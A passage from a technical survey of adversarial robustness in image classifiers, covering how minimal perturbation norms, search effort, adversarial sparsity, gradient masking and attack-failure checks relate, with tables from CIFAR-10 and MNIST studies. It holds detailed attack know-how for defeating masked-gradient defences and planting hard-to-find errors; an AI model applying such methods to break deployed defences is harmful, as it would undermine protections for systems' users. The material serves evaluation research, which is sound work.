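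Selecting images on purpose is a bigger problem, because images on which the network was less certain tended to need smaller perturbations. The best simple predictor of the L2 norm was the ratio of the second-highest class probability to the highest, with a correlation between −0.54 and −0.64, depending on the attack. A researcher who keeps only images that a network classifies confidently will therefore tend to get larger norms from the same network and attack. Requiring all seven networks to be correct had already removed 62% of the validation images, probably including many of the most fragile.

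Ozbulak's team proposes dropping the images at both ends of this ratio to make results more stable. Dropping them reduced the largest difference in average L2 norm from 1.01 to 0.71. The method suits a comparison between two attacks, but it would hide the fragile images from anyone measuring how robust a network is.

### Hard examples

An image can also be hard in the sense that the network struggles to learn its label. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) connect the two senses using a simple linear classifier in which hard examples are those closest to the decision boundary. They prove that, under certain conditions, perturbing the inputs increases the difference in difficulty between hard and easy examples, and a larger perturbation budget increases it further.

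In one set of experiments, an image's hardness was how often a network misclassified it during training on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training then continued without either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest of the 50,000 training images.

| Training images | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

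Removing the hardest images made the network slightly more robust but less accurate. Lee's team argue that a network can fit such images under attack only by memorizing them. The network resisted attacks on up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest images when they were included in adversarial training, but on none of them when they were left out. On the 5,000 easiest images, it kept a good part of its robustness even without training on them.

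A network trained only on the 10,000 hardest images reached 77.6% accuracy with ordinary training, almost the same as one trained on the 10,000 easiest. With adversarial training, the hard images gave a robust accuracy of 8.7%, below the 10% expected from guessing, while the easy images gave 39.6%. The hard images therefore contained enough information for ordinary classification but very little that a network could use to classify correctly under attack.

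If a network memorizes its hard training images, they will be farther from the boundary than similar test images. This could be why the smallest critical epsilon in Bosman's PGD-trained networks was 0.017 on training images but 0.007 on test images, although each minimum depends on a single image, so the difference could be chance. Lee did not measure distances, so the experiments don't establish that the images a network learns last are nearest its boundary.

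### Different kinds of error at different sizes

Small and large perturbations may also work in different ways. Some adversarial perturbations alter non-robust features, which are faint patterns that help predict the class but that people don't notice. Others exploit a flaw in one particular network, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) calls these adversarial bugs.

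To tell features from bugs, the team trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their seeds. If a perturbation alters real features of the data, it should change these networks' predictions too. The team averaged the four networks' class probabilities for the original image and for the altered one, then measured the distance between the two averages. They divided this by the typical distance between real images of the two classes. A score of 1 means that the perturbation changes the averaged probabilities as much as switching to a real image of the new class typically would, and a score near 0 indicates a bug.

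The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a targeted PGD attack, and the share of successful perturbations with a score below 0.1.

| L-infinity budget | Ordinary training: robust accuracy | Ordinary training: score below 0.1 | Adversarial training: robust accuracy | Adversarial training: score below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | Not reported |
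| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | Not reported | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | Not reported | Not reported | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Crawford's team conclude that bugs often need smaller perturbations than features do. But PGD keeps perturbing an image after its label has changed, so a larger budget also moves the image deeper into the wrong class, where other networks are more likely to assign it the same wrong label. The table therefore doesn't show whether an image with a large minimal perturbation has a feature-based error at its boundary. A minimum-norm attack, scored in the same way, would test this better.

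Other evidence also suggests that the two kinds of error are distinct. The team deliberately created perturbations that fooled one network but not the others, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the images, as in training. About 86% of the images went back to their correct label, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept the wrong label 95% of the time.

They also tried sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and lowered the share of scores below 0.1 from 64.3% to 27.8%. They then measured the distance to feature-based errors by running FMN with gradients from the four other networks. The average L-infinity norm was 0.013 with or without sharpness-aware minimization, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. Sharpness-aware minimization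 seems to have removed some of the nearest errors without moving the feature-based ones. A single histogram of minimal norms may therefore mix two kinds of weakness that a defence can affect separately.

### Fragile inputs behind a good average

Distances vary widely between images in all these measurements. In Crawford's CIFAR-10 figures, the L-infinity norm had a mean of 0.013 and a standard deviation of 0.006, which rose to 0.051 and 0.024 after adversarial training. In both cases the standard deviation is almost half the mean, as it was for several of Bosman's MNIST networks. Adversarial training made the typical distance about four times as large, and the spread grew in about the same proportion.

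A high mean norm does not protect against an attacker who can pick the most fragile input. Ordinary noise also causes errors mainly on fragile inputs.

One way to measure the low end of the distribution is to average only the worst cases. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) does this for a classifier's margins, using inputs drawn from several random distributions. For a heavy-tailed distribution, the central statistics looked acceptable, but the average margin over the worst 20% of cases was negative. The same calculation works for norms. Models A and B both have a mean norm of 0.5, but the mean of the two smallest norms is 0.25 for A and 0.05 for B.

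Small samples can miss the most fragile inputs. None of the 99 training images that the network classified correctly had an error within 0.012, but at least one of its 99 test images had a critical epsilon of 0.005. If 1% of all inputs are this fragile, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 1,000 has about a 0.004% chance.

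## What it means for a perturbation to be hard to find

It is tempting to read a large norm as a sign that the attack had to work hard, but "hard" can mean several things. Suppose we move away from an image in a straight line until the network first makes an error. Yuan and colleagues call the distance covered the radius of that direction, and set it to infinity if the line never meets an error. An error can then be hard to find in three senses:

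- Distance: even the best direction has a large radius.
- Rarity: few directions have a radius within the budget.
- Effort: the attack needs many steps, restarts or queries to find an error.

A perturbation's norm gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but it doesn't directly measure how rare adversarial perturbations are or how much effort the attack took. Distance and rarity depend on the network, the image and the chosen norm, while effort also depends on the attack. On one MNIST network, the five L2 attacks that Pintor and colleagues compared needed between 24 and 799 queries to get within 10% of the norms they reached after 1,000.

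The argument from a large norm to a hard search has three premises:

1. The norm that the attack found is close to the minimal one.
2. The farther away the nearest error is, the less of the searched region errors fill.
3. The less of the region errors fill, the longer the attack has to search.

### How close attacks come to the minimum

The first premise can hold only for minimum-norm attacks, because norms from fixed-budget attacks cluster at the budget. In the test by Carlini and colleagues, the true minimum norm was on average about 12% smaller than the norm found by a single strong attack.

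A pool of attacks comes closer to the exact minimum. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) ran six attacks and random noise on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using nine small networks per dataset. They kept the smallest L-infinity perturbation for each image and compared it with the exact minimum computed by a solver. The pool's norms averaged 4.1% above the minimum on MNIST and 2.2% above it on CIFAR-10. With faster settings, the figures were 4.7% and 2.0%, so giving the attacks more computation barely changed the norms.

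The largest of these networks had only about 80,000 parameters. The comparison also leaves out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the solver did not reach a proven optimum. Attacks may have done worse on those cases.

In theory, attacks can do much worse. Marro and Lombardi prove that even deciding whether a ReLU network has an error within a given L-infinity distance is NP-hard. They build networks that compute logical formulas, so finding an error means finding values that make the formula true. The small gaps they measured suggest that ordinary training rarely produces such difficult cases, at least in small networks.

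### How much of the region errors fill

A fixed-budget attack searches the region within its budget. If the decision boundary is flat, errors fill a rapidly shrinking share of that region as the boundary moves away from the image. A bound that Sutton's team proved limits errors to 1% of the volume of a 784-dimensional L2 ball when the boundary's distance from the image is 10% of the budget, and to about 6 parts in 100 million when it is 20%.

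If the decision boundary bends, the distance to the nearest error does not determine how much volume the errors occupy, because that error could belong to a huge region or a tiny pocket. Szegedy's team suggested that adversarial examples might lie in isolated pockets. Paiton and colleagues argue that their measurements contradict this, since the boundary stayed close to the image along as many as 50 mutually perpendicular directions and in the directions between them.

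However, 50 directions are few compared with the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. On average, only 1.6% of a random perturbation's squared length lies in that 50-dimensional subspace. Errors can therefore be common within the subspace and still take up almost none of the whole region's volume.

In the same study, adversarial training increased the distance from images to the decision boundary, but it also made the wrong classes near an image more diverse for every CIFAR-10 class except birds and ships.

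### Why volume does not determine the search

A gradient attack starts at one point and follows the slope, so unlike random sampling, it can reach an error from far outside the error region. The starting points that lead it there form the region's basin of attraction.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that the success rate of PGD from one random start equals the share of the region that lies in the basin of some error, meaning the set of starting points from which PGD reaches that error. They expected nearby errors to have larger basins. To test this, they computed true distances by translating each network into linear constraints and binary variables that a solver can handle exactly.

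The experiment used four MNIST networks with the same design, each trained to be robust within a different L-infinity budget (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4). Test images that had an error within the budget were grouped by their true distance to the nearest error, in bins 0.01 wide, and PGD was run once on each image from a random start.

PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest error was close to the image, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the budget. At the same distance, PGD also succeeded less often on the networks trained for larger budgets, as long as the distance was well below the budgets being compared.

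The paper's error rates show how much PGD missed overall on these networks. The table excludes images that the network misclassified without an attack.

| Budget | Test images with an error within the budget | Test images on which PGD found one | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 5.3% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 14.4% | 11.3% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 43% |

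The fall in success near the budget fits the argument from volume, because when the nearest error is just inside the budget, little room is left for others. The difference between networks at the same distance is harder to explain. If the boundary were flat, a larger budget would let errors fill a larger share of the region, and PGD should have done better. The errors may have formed pockets of limited size, which fill a smaller share of a larger region, or the gradients may have led PGD to them less reliably. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

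The training method also matters when the budget stays the same. On a network with a different kind of robust training, PGD missed at least 28% of the errors within 0.1, compared with 11% in the first row of the table.

Distance from the decision boundary can make a search harder even when the volume of the error region stays the same. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* found that gradients far from the boundary were increasingly likely to vanish in networks trained long past the point of lowest test loss. A gradient attack that starts where the gradient has vanished has no direction to follow, however large the error region is.

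### A near error that is hard to find

Suppose an input has 25 values, the L-infinity budget is 0.01, and the classifier errs only if every value rises by between 0.009 and 0.01. Suppose also that the margin is constant elsewhere within the budget. The smallest perturbation that causes an error has a norm of 0.009, about two steps on the 0–255 scale, so this input is extremely fragile as measured by distance.

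Each value can move within a range of width 0.02, and the errors occupy a width of 0.001, or one twentieth of that range. Across all 25 values, the pocket of errors fills 1/20²⁵ of the region, about 3 × 10⁻³³. The gradient is zero outside the pocket, so PGD stays where it starts and does no better than guessing.

If we now change the margin so that it decreases gradually towards the pocket from every side, PGD will find the error from any starting point. The pocket is as near and as small as before, but its basin has grown from almost nothing to the whole region.

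Small basins can occur in trained networks too. Tjeng and colleagues suggested that training a network to have as many errors as possible just inside the budget could make it look robust to PGD. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers. They trained 26 small networks on random inputs of 10 to 75 values and planted errors near ten inputs per network, each error at least 98% of the budget away from its input. One part of the training made the network err at the planted points, while adversarial training removed errors elsewhere.

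In one study, researchers planted 260 errors and limited how far the wrong class could lead at each planted point, because a large lead made the error easier for attacks to find. AutoAttack and 1,000 PGD restarts of 5,000 steps each (five million steps per input) failed to find 206 of them. If these errors' basins had covered even 0.3% of the region around an input, 1,000 random starts would have had a 95% chance of landing in one.

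In the two networks the team examined more closely, the planted errors were on average only 0.0003 and 0.0007 from the decision boundary, with budgets of 0.5 and 0.2. The attacks also found nothing around the inputs without planted errors, so their results did not distinguish the two groups.

Training can produce errors that a very long gradient search misses, as these cases show. But the errors are artificial, and the networks are tiny. The errors are also near the edge of the budget, so they aren't evidence that an error very close to the original input can be this well hidden.

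The test exposed bugs in three established verifiers, which had wrongly claimed to prove that some of these inputs were safe. Distances computed by a verifier are therefore only as reliable as its software. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of the test in which every case contains an error, so any claimed proof of safety probably indicates a bug.

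### A distant error that is easy to find

In another example, a linear classifier gives each of 784 pixel values a weight of 1, and an image has a margin of 235.2. If every value can decrease far enough, the L-infinity distance is 235.2/784 = 0.3, more than 30 times the distance in the pocket example. Because the gradient is the same everywhere, one backward pass gives the best direction, and one forward pass confirms that a step of just over 0.3 causes an error.

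Errors fill almost none of the region here too. With a budget of 0.4, a random perturbation would have to lower the margin by 36 standard deviations to cause an error. The second premise is true, but the third fails because every starting point lies in the basin.

Measurements by Pintor and colleagues show that, in real networks, an attack can need only a short search even when the perturbation it finds has a large norm. The table gives the median norm that their FMN attack found on each of four MNIST networks, and the number of queries it needed to get within 10% of the norm it reached after 1,000 queries.

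| Training | L2 norm | Queries for L2 | L-infinity norm | Queries for L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.41 | 16 | 0.134 | 9 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 2.50 | 16 | 0.226 | 22 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 1.23 | 94 | 0.339 | 10 |
| With proved bounds, L-infinity | 0.94 | 190 | 0.404 | 5 |

In L2, the network with the smallest norm needed the most queries, nearly 12 times as many as the network with the largest norm. The network with the smallest L2 norm also had the largest L-infinity norm, yet it needed the fewest queries in L-infinity. The norm was therefore a misleading measure of search effort for these networks in both cases.

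Pintor's team suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the images slow FMN down on some robust networks. On the network in the last row, another attack found a median L2 norm of 0.79, so the true median distance is smaller than FMN's figure.

The query counts measure how quickly the norm settled, not when the attack first caused an error. An attack that gets stuck early also has a low count, because it soon gets within 10% of its own poor final result. Getting stuck is unlikely to explain FMN's five queries for L-infinity, because the best attack in the comparison reached a median norm of 0.402, almost the same as FMN's.

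### Adversarial sparsity

Robust accuracy counts an image with one successful perturbation the same as an image with billions of them. *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2023) proposes adversarial sparsity, which measures how much freedom an attack needs, starting from a random direction, to find an error. Higher sparsity means that successful perturbations are rarer.

A perturbation is sparse in the L0 sense if it changes few values. Adversarial sparsity is unrelated to how many values change. In its L-infinity version, every perturbation changes every value by the full budget, unless the limits on pixel values prevent it.

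For L2, the measure works as follows:

1. Choose a random direction.
2. Allow only perturbations that have a length of exactly ε and lie within an angle α of that direction.
3. Run PGD under this restriction, and use a binary search to find the smallest α at which it succeeds.
4. Average the result over 100 random directions.

The L-infinity version starts from a random perturbation that changes every value by +ε or −ε. The attack may reverse the signs of only m randomly chosen values, and the sparsity is the smallest m at which it succeeds, again averaged over random starts. Testing 100 directions, with ten search steps per direction and 20 PGD steps per search step, requires 20,000 PGD steps per image, which takes a few seconds for a CIFAR-10 image on a ResNet-18.

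If k of the 2ⁿ possible sign patterns were successful L-infinity perturbations, scattered at random, the sparsity would be roughly n − log₂ k. An ordinary ResNet-18 has an average sparsity of 56.8, which by this formula means that about one pattern in 10¹⁷ succeeds. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a sparsity of 277, about one in 10⁸³ succeeds.

But successful perturbations may cluster. Olivier and Raj give the example of a model that errs whenever the bottom-left pixel value rises. Half of all patterns succeed, so half of the random starts need no changes. The other half succeed only once that value is among the m that the attack may change, which requires an m of 1,536 on average for a CIFAR-10 image. The overall sparsity is therefore 768, far above the average for any robust model in the study, even though errors are extremely common.

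The table shows how the measure separates CIFAR-10 models with equal robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Model | Robust accuracy | L-infinity sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0% | 56.8 |
| The same model with JPEG compression of the input | 0% | 80.9 |
| ResNet-18, trained on images patched together from several others | 0% | 105 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 57.5% | 209 |
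| WideResNet-34, adversarial training | 57.5% | 227 |

Olivier and Raj conclude that JPEG compression gives partial protection against L-infinity attacks, although strong attacks break it completely. In L2, however, compression lowered the sparsity slightly, from 0.180 to 0.161 radians. The L-infinity result depends on the restricted PGD attack finding the errors that exist. Measured sparsity is an upper bound, like a norm from an attack, so gradient masking could raise measured sparsity without removing any perturbations.

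Comparisons between models with different robust accuracy are less informative, because the average sparsity covers only images on which the attack succeeds. Olivier and Raj suggest that more robust models first protect the images with the fewest successful perturbations, which removes the highest values from the average. Among the adversarially trained models, the one with the highest robust accuracy, 65.8%, had the lowest L-infinity sparsity, 202, while a model with 47.2% had the highest, 277.

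### Whether sparsity adds anything to distance

Olivier and Raj point out that a model could have a very small minimal perturbation and still have few successful perturbations at a larger radius. But their tables compare sparsity with robust accuracy, not with minimal norms, so two models with 0% robust accuracy might differ in sparsity only because one model's errors are farther from the original inputs.

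If the decision boundary were flat, sparsity and distance would be closely linked in L2. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary, so to reach a boundary at distance d with a perturbation of norm ε, the attack must turn away from the random direction by an angle whose sine is about d/ε. With ε = 0.5, the undefended network's sparsity of 0.180 radians (about 10 degrees) would correspond to a distance of 0.09, and the sparsity of 0.553 radians for the ResNet-18 with Mądry's adversarial training would correspond to 0.26.

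If this link holds, sparsity should fall gradually as the radius grows, because the same distance corresponds to a smaller angle at a larger radius. Olivier and Raj found this pattern for the undefended network, whose robust accuracy soon dropped to zero while its sparsity kept shrinking slowly towards zero.

A flat boundary would also explain why the result hardly depends on the random direction. The standard deviation between directions would be about 0.018 radians, and Olivier and Raj report values below 0.022. A curved boundary could produce similar results, but these results suggest that L2 sparsity may largely be distance expressed in another unit.

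The L-infinity figures don't fit this explanation. If a flat boundary were at half the budget, the attack would need to control about half of the 3,072 values, but attacks on the adversarially trained models averaged only 202 to 277 values. The random starting perturbation may move the image much closer to an error, since changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74. L-infinity sparsity therefore seems to provide information beyond the distance.

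Sparsity also doesn't measure errors at distances smaller than the chosen radius. For a network adversarially trained at an L2 radius of 0.5, sparsity peaked at that radius and was lower at slightly smaller ones. Olivier and Raj suggest that training had removed errors at that radius while leaving some closer to the image.

Sparsity, like distance, varies greatly between images. For the undefended network, L2 sparsity had a mean of 0.180 and a standard deviation of 0.144 across images. Mean sparsity can therefore hide images whose errors are very common, just as a mean norm can hide images whose errors are very close.

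### What to record beside the norm

Since the norm says so little about effort, an experimenter has to record effort separately. For each image, the most useful records are:

- the steps and queries before the first error
- the number of restarts and how many of them succeeded
- the total number of queries, including those used for tuning
- the smallest norm found so far at several query counts

A report should count the queries made before the first error separately from those used to shrink the perturbation afterwards. Label-only attacks need many queries just to measure a norm. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that locating the boundary to within 0.001 usually takes about 20 queries per direction. Its method compares two directions at the same distance and drops one as soon as it fails, which lowers the average to about 13 queries per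 comparison. An attack that tries a hundred directions can therefore use over a thousand queries on measurement after finding an error.

If the attack never succeeds on an image, that image should be recorded as needing more queries than the limit. Leaving such images out would make the average search look shorter, just as leaving out failures lowers the mean norm.

The number of successful restarts is more informative than whether any of them succeeded. If starting points are random, the share that succeed estimates the size of the basin. An attack needs two restarts on average if the basin covers 50% of starting points, and a hundred if it covers 1%. Some attacks use earlier results to choose where to restart, which changes what the share measures. For example, Croce and Hein restart FAB from points half as far from the original input as the best adversarial example found so far.

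The number of queries an attack uses depends on whether backward passes are counted. Croce and Hein estimate that each FAB iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and each restart adds three forward passes at the end. Three restarts of 500 iterations each therefore use 3,009 forward and 1,500 backward passes. That is 4,509 queries counting both kinds, or 3,009 counting only forward passes, as Pintor and colleagues do. Recording the two separately avoids the ambiguity.

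Tuning can take more queries than the attack itself. Pintor's team ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points, used at least 1,000 forward passes each time, and kept the best result. When they instead used one setting for all images, the median L0 norm that the BB attack found on one MNIST network rose from 8 to 152, and FMN's rose from 9 to 33. On its own, the norm of 152 could make the network look robust, but the attack needed different settings for different images.

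Pintor's team also plot the median norm against the number of queries. If the curve is still falling at the end, the final norm partly reflects the query limit. A flat curve means the attack has stopped improving, because it is either near the minimum or stuck. The same plot for a single image shows details that are not visible in the median.

Suppose two images both end with an L-infinity norm of 0.07 after ten random restarts of 1,000 queries each.

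| Record | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final norm | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Queries before the first error | 6 | 8,400 |
| Successful restarts | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Smallest norm after 1,000 queries | 0.07 | No error found |
| Smallest norm after 5,000 queries | 0.07 | No error found |

Image 2 was far harder for this attack than Image 1, though their norms alone don't show the difference. Its norm is also a less reliable estimate of the distance to the nearest error. If all ten restarts on Image 1 ended near 0.07, an eleventh is unlikely to find a much smaller perturbation. Only one restart succeeded on Image 2, so the attack found only one error and may have missed a closer one.

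## Telling a robust model from a weak attack

Croce and Hein compared FAB with DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and LRA, which also look for small L2 perturbations. LRA is a slow attack that searches the linear pieces of a ReLU network. The table gives each attack's mean L2 perturbation norm over the images on which it succeeded.

| Images and training | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | LRA | FAB |
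|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, adversarial for L2 | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.25 | 2.24 |
| MNIST, adversarial for L-infinity | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial for L2 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial for L-infinity | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

On the MNIST network trained for L-infinity robustness, the mean perturbation norm is 4.95 for DeepFool and 1.12 for FAB. FAB found an error for every test image, so the mean norm of the smallest successful perturbations can't be higher than 1.12. More than three quarters of DeepFool's mean therefore comes from its failure to find smaller perturbations.

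From DeepFool's norms alone, one would conclude that L-infinity training moved errors more than four times as far away in L2, farther than L2 training did. By FAB's norms, L-infinity training increased the mean L2 distance by only 12%, while L2 training more than doubled it.

The Carlini–Wagner attack did even worse on this network than its mean of 1.76 suggests. At an L2 budget of 3, it left 46.8% of the images correctly classified. If it had found larger perturbations for all of those, its mean would have been above 2. For the mean to be 1.76, the attack must have found no error at any size for more than a quarter of the images.

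On CIFAR-10, the mean perturbation norms from the Carlini–Wagner attack, LRA and FAB agree to within 0.02 on all three networks. DeepFool's means are about 30% higher, as expected, because it stops at the first error it finds. When attacks that search in different ways reach nearly the same norms, those norms are probably close to the minimum, although the attacks could all have missed the same errors.

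FAB was not the best attack in every norm. On the same MNIST network, at an L-infinity budget of 0.35, FAB left 23.8% of the images correctly classified after 100 restarts, while PGD left only 13.8%.

### Gradient masking

Croce and Hein attribute the failures on this MNIST network to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attack although small adversarial perturbations exist. A very confident network can mask its gradients just by having large scores. The gradient of cross-entropy, the loss that PGD usually follows, is

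Σ pⱼ × (gⱼ − g_c)

where the sum runs over the wrong classes, pⱼ is the probability the network gives to class j, and gⱼ and g_c are the gradients of the scores for class j and the correct class. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 10. The wrong class then has a probability of about 0.00005, which is small but usable. If we multiply both scores by 20, the probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The whole gradient is then zero and PGD can't move, although the decision boundary is exactly where it was.

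PGD with a budget of 8/255 left a CIFAR-10 defence from 2020 with an accuracy of 90.2%. When Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a million, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9%, and larger steps reduced it to 2.5%. FAB, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, reduced accuracy to 0.3% without any adjustment.

Some defences mask gradients in other ways, such as rounding the pixel values, which leaves the attack no slope to follow, or randomly changing the input. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) introduced *AutoAdvExBench*, which tests whether AI agents can break published defences. They call masked and obfuscated gradients the most common reason for incorrect claims of robustness, and count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

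Masking can make the attack fail on some images, whose norms are then missing from the mean. It can also send the attack across the boundary by a roundabout route, which produces large perturbations and gives the distribution of norms a long upper tail unrelated to the true distances.

Attack failures appear as a flat stretch on a robustness curve. The table gives the accuracy of the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network under two L1 attacks, each with 100 restarts.

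| L1 budget | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46.2% | 37.9% |
| 8.75 | 36.8% | 20.2% |
| 12.5 | 33.9% | 8.7% |
| 16.25 | 33.1% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 32.8% | 1.3% |

PGD failed on a third of the images at almost any L1 perturbation size, but FAB found errors for nearly all of them. A curve that levels off well above zero is a good reason to try another attack, although it could also flatten because some images really are much further from the boundary than the others.

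### Changing the search

The simplest check is to give the attack more steps or more restarts. If the norms hardly change, the attack has converged, although it may be stuck at a poor solution. The table shows how robust accuracy changed with the number of restarts for two MNIST networks, an ordinary one attacked with an L2 budget of 1.5 and one trained for L-infinity robustness attacked with an L2 budget of 2.

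| Training and attack | 1 restart | 10 restarts | 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, PGD | 9.8% | 8.8% | 8.2% |
| Ordinary, FAB | 7.8% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 77.8% | 67.0% | 57.8% |
| Adversarial, FAB | 15.6% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

On the ordinary network, one run of either PGD or FAB gives almost the same result as 100 runs. On the adversarially trained network, PGD's result is still falling after 100 restarts, so it isn't final. But one run of FAB gave a much lower result than 100 runs of PGD, so using a better attack helps more than adding restarts.

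Another check is to change the loss. A loss based on the difference between two scores avoids the vanishing probabilities that stopped PGD on the 2020 defence. If the norms are much smaller with the new loss, the old norms were mostly a result of the old loss.

Gradient-free attacks use only the network's outputs. A white-box attack has the same information plus the gradients, so it should do at least as well with a similar number of queries. If a gradient-free attack finds smaller perturbations than a white-box one, the gradients are probably misleading. Carlini and colleagues note that gradient-free search alone often breaks a defence, though white-box attacks often do better.

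A gradient can exist and still be useless to an attack, so checking that it exists isn't enough. In *AutoAdvExBench*, the AI agents first had to run a single gradient step to see whether it raised the error rate. One agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, obtained a gradient for 22 of 51 defences, but the single step worked for only 13. In one of the failures, the agent had written its own substitute gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which was nonzero but useless as a direction.

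For small networks, a verifier can determine whether large perturbations reflect a robust model or a weak attack. Where solvers have computed exact L-infinity minima, the best of several attacks came within a few per cent of them on average. No such comparison exists for the large networks whose robustness people usually want to measure.

### Six signs of a failed attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned the search for such problems into six automatic tests.

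| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Compute the gradient as if the faulty component passed its input on unchanged |
| Noisy gradient | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over many random versions |
| Lost success | The last image is classified correctly, but an earlier one was not | Return the best image instead of the last |
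| Unfinished search | The loss is still improving in the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Wrong model | The perturbation fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Dead end | The attack fails even with no limit on the norm | Change the loss |

The noise test evaluates the loss at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 from the image. To detect an unfinished search, the team track the lowest loss found so far (a lower loss means the attack is closer to succeeding). They divide its fall over the last ten steps by its fall over the whole run, and count a result of 1% or more as a failure. If the lowest loss falls from 5 to 1 over the run, and from 1.2 to 1 in the last ten steps, the result is 0.2/4, or 5%, so the attack needs more steps. For a minimum-norm attack, we could do the same calculation with the smallest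 norm found so far.

In the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks, PGD returned the last image it reached, even if only an earlier image was adversarial. In those cases, someone collecting norms from these libraries would have recorded a failure although the attack had found an adversarial image.

When a defence contains a step with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression, researchers may attack a stand-in for the defence instead. In one published evaluation, the researchers removed the compression, attacked what was left and then tested the adversarial examples on the full defence. An attack like this may fail only because it was designed without the compression.

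Pintor and colleagues recommend running the first two tests on a small sample of images before the full attack, because either problem would make that attack pointless. The next three tests come after the attack. If they detect no problem and the attack still fails, the last test removes the limit on the norm, after which the attack should always succeed.

Even if all six tests find no problems, a stronger attack might still succeed. The team compare this with software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't prove that the software has no others.

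### The attack frontier

When several attacks have run on the same images, the attack frontier for an image x is

d*(x) = the smallest d_a(x) over all attacks a in the pool

where d_a(x) is the norm that attack a found for image x. The frontier gives a robustness curve that is at least as low as the curve of any single attack in the pool. It shows how far each attack is from the best known result, which a single attack's own norms can't show.

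The optimality score of Cinà and colleagues, which Scionis and colleagues call the Attack Optimality Index (AOI), measures this gap:

AOI(a) = (ρ(0) × ε_max − A_a) / (ρ(0) × ε_max − A*)

Here ρ(0) is the model's accuracy without an attack, ε_max is the largest norm on the frontier, and A_a and A* are the areas under the attack's and the frontier's robustness curves, up to ε_max. An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1, and one that finds no adversarial perturbation within ε_max scores 0. Averaging the index over several models gives a global score.

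Suppose two attacks run on four images that the model classifies correctly.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area up to 0.6 | AOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 86% |
| Second attack | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.475 | 71% |
| Frontier | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.425 | 100% |

If we add a third attack that finds perturbations half as large as the frontier's, the largest norm on the new frontier is 0.3, and the scores of the first two attacks fall to 29% and 0%, although their norms haven't changed. The index only measures how good an attack is compared with the others in its pool.

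An attack's norms can be further from the frontier than a high index suggests. If the frontier's mean norm is a tenth of its largest, an attack whose norms are all 10% larger than the frontier's still scores about 99%, so differences of one percentage point near the top of the scale can matter.

### The same attack in different libraries

AttackBench, the benchmark that Cinà and colleagues built around this index, compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks in more than 800 configurations. Each attack runs on a wrapped copy of the network that counts every forward and backward pass and stops the attack at the query limit. The wrapper also keeps the best adversarial image, so an attack that returns its last image still gets credit for a better one it found earlier. None of this requires changing the attack's code.

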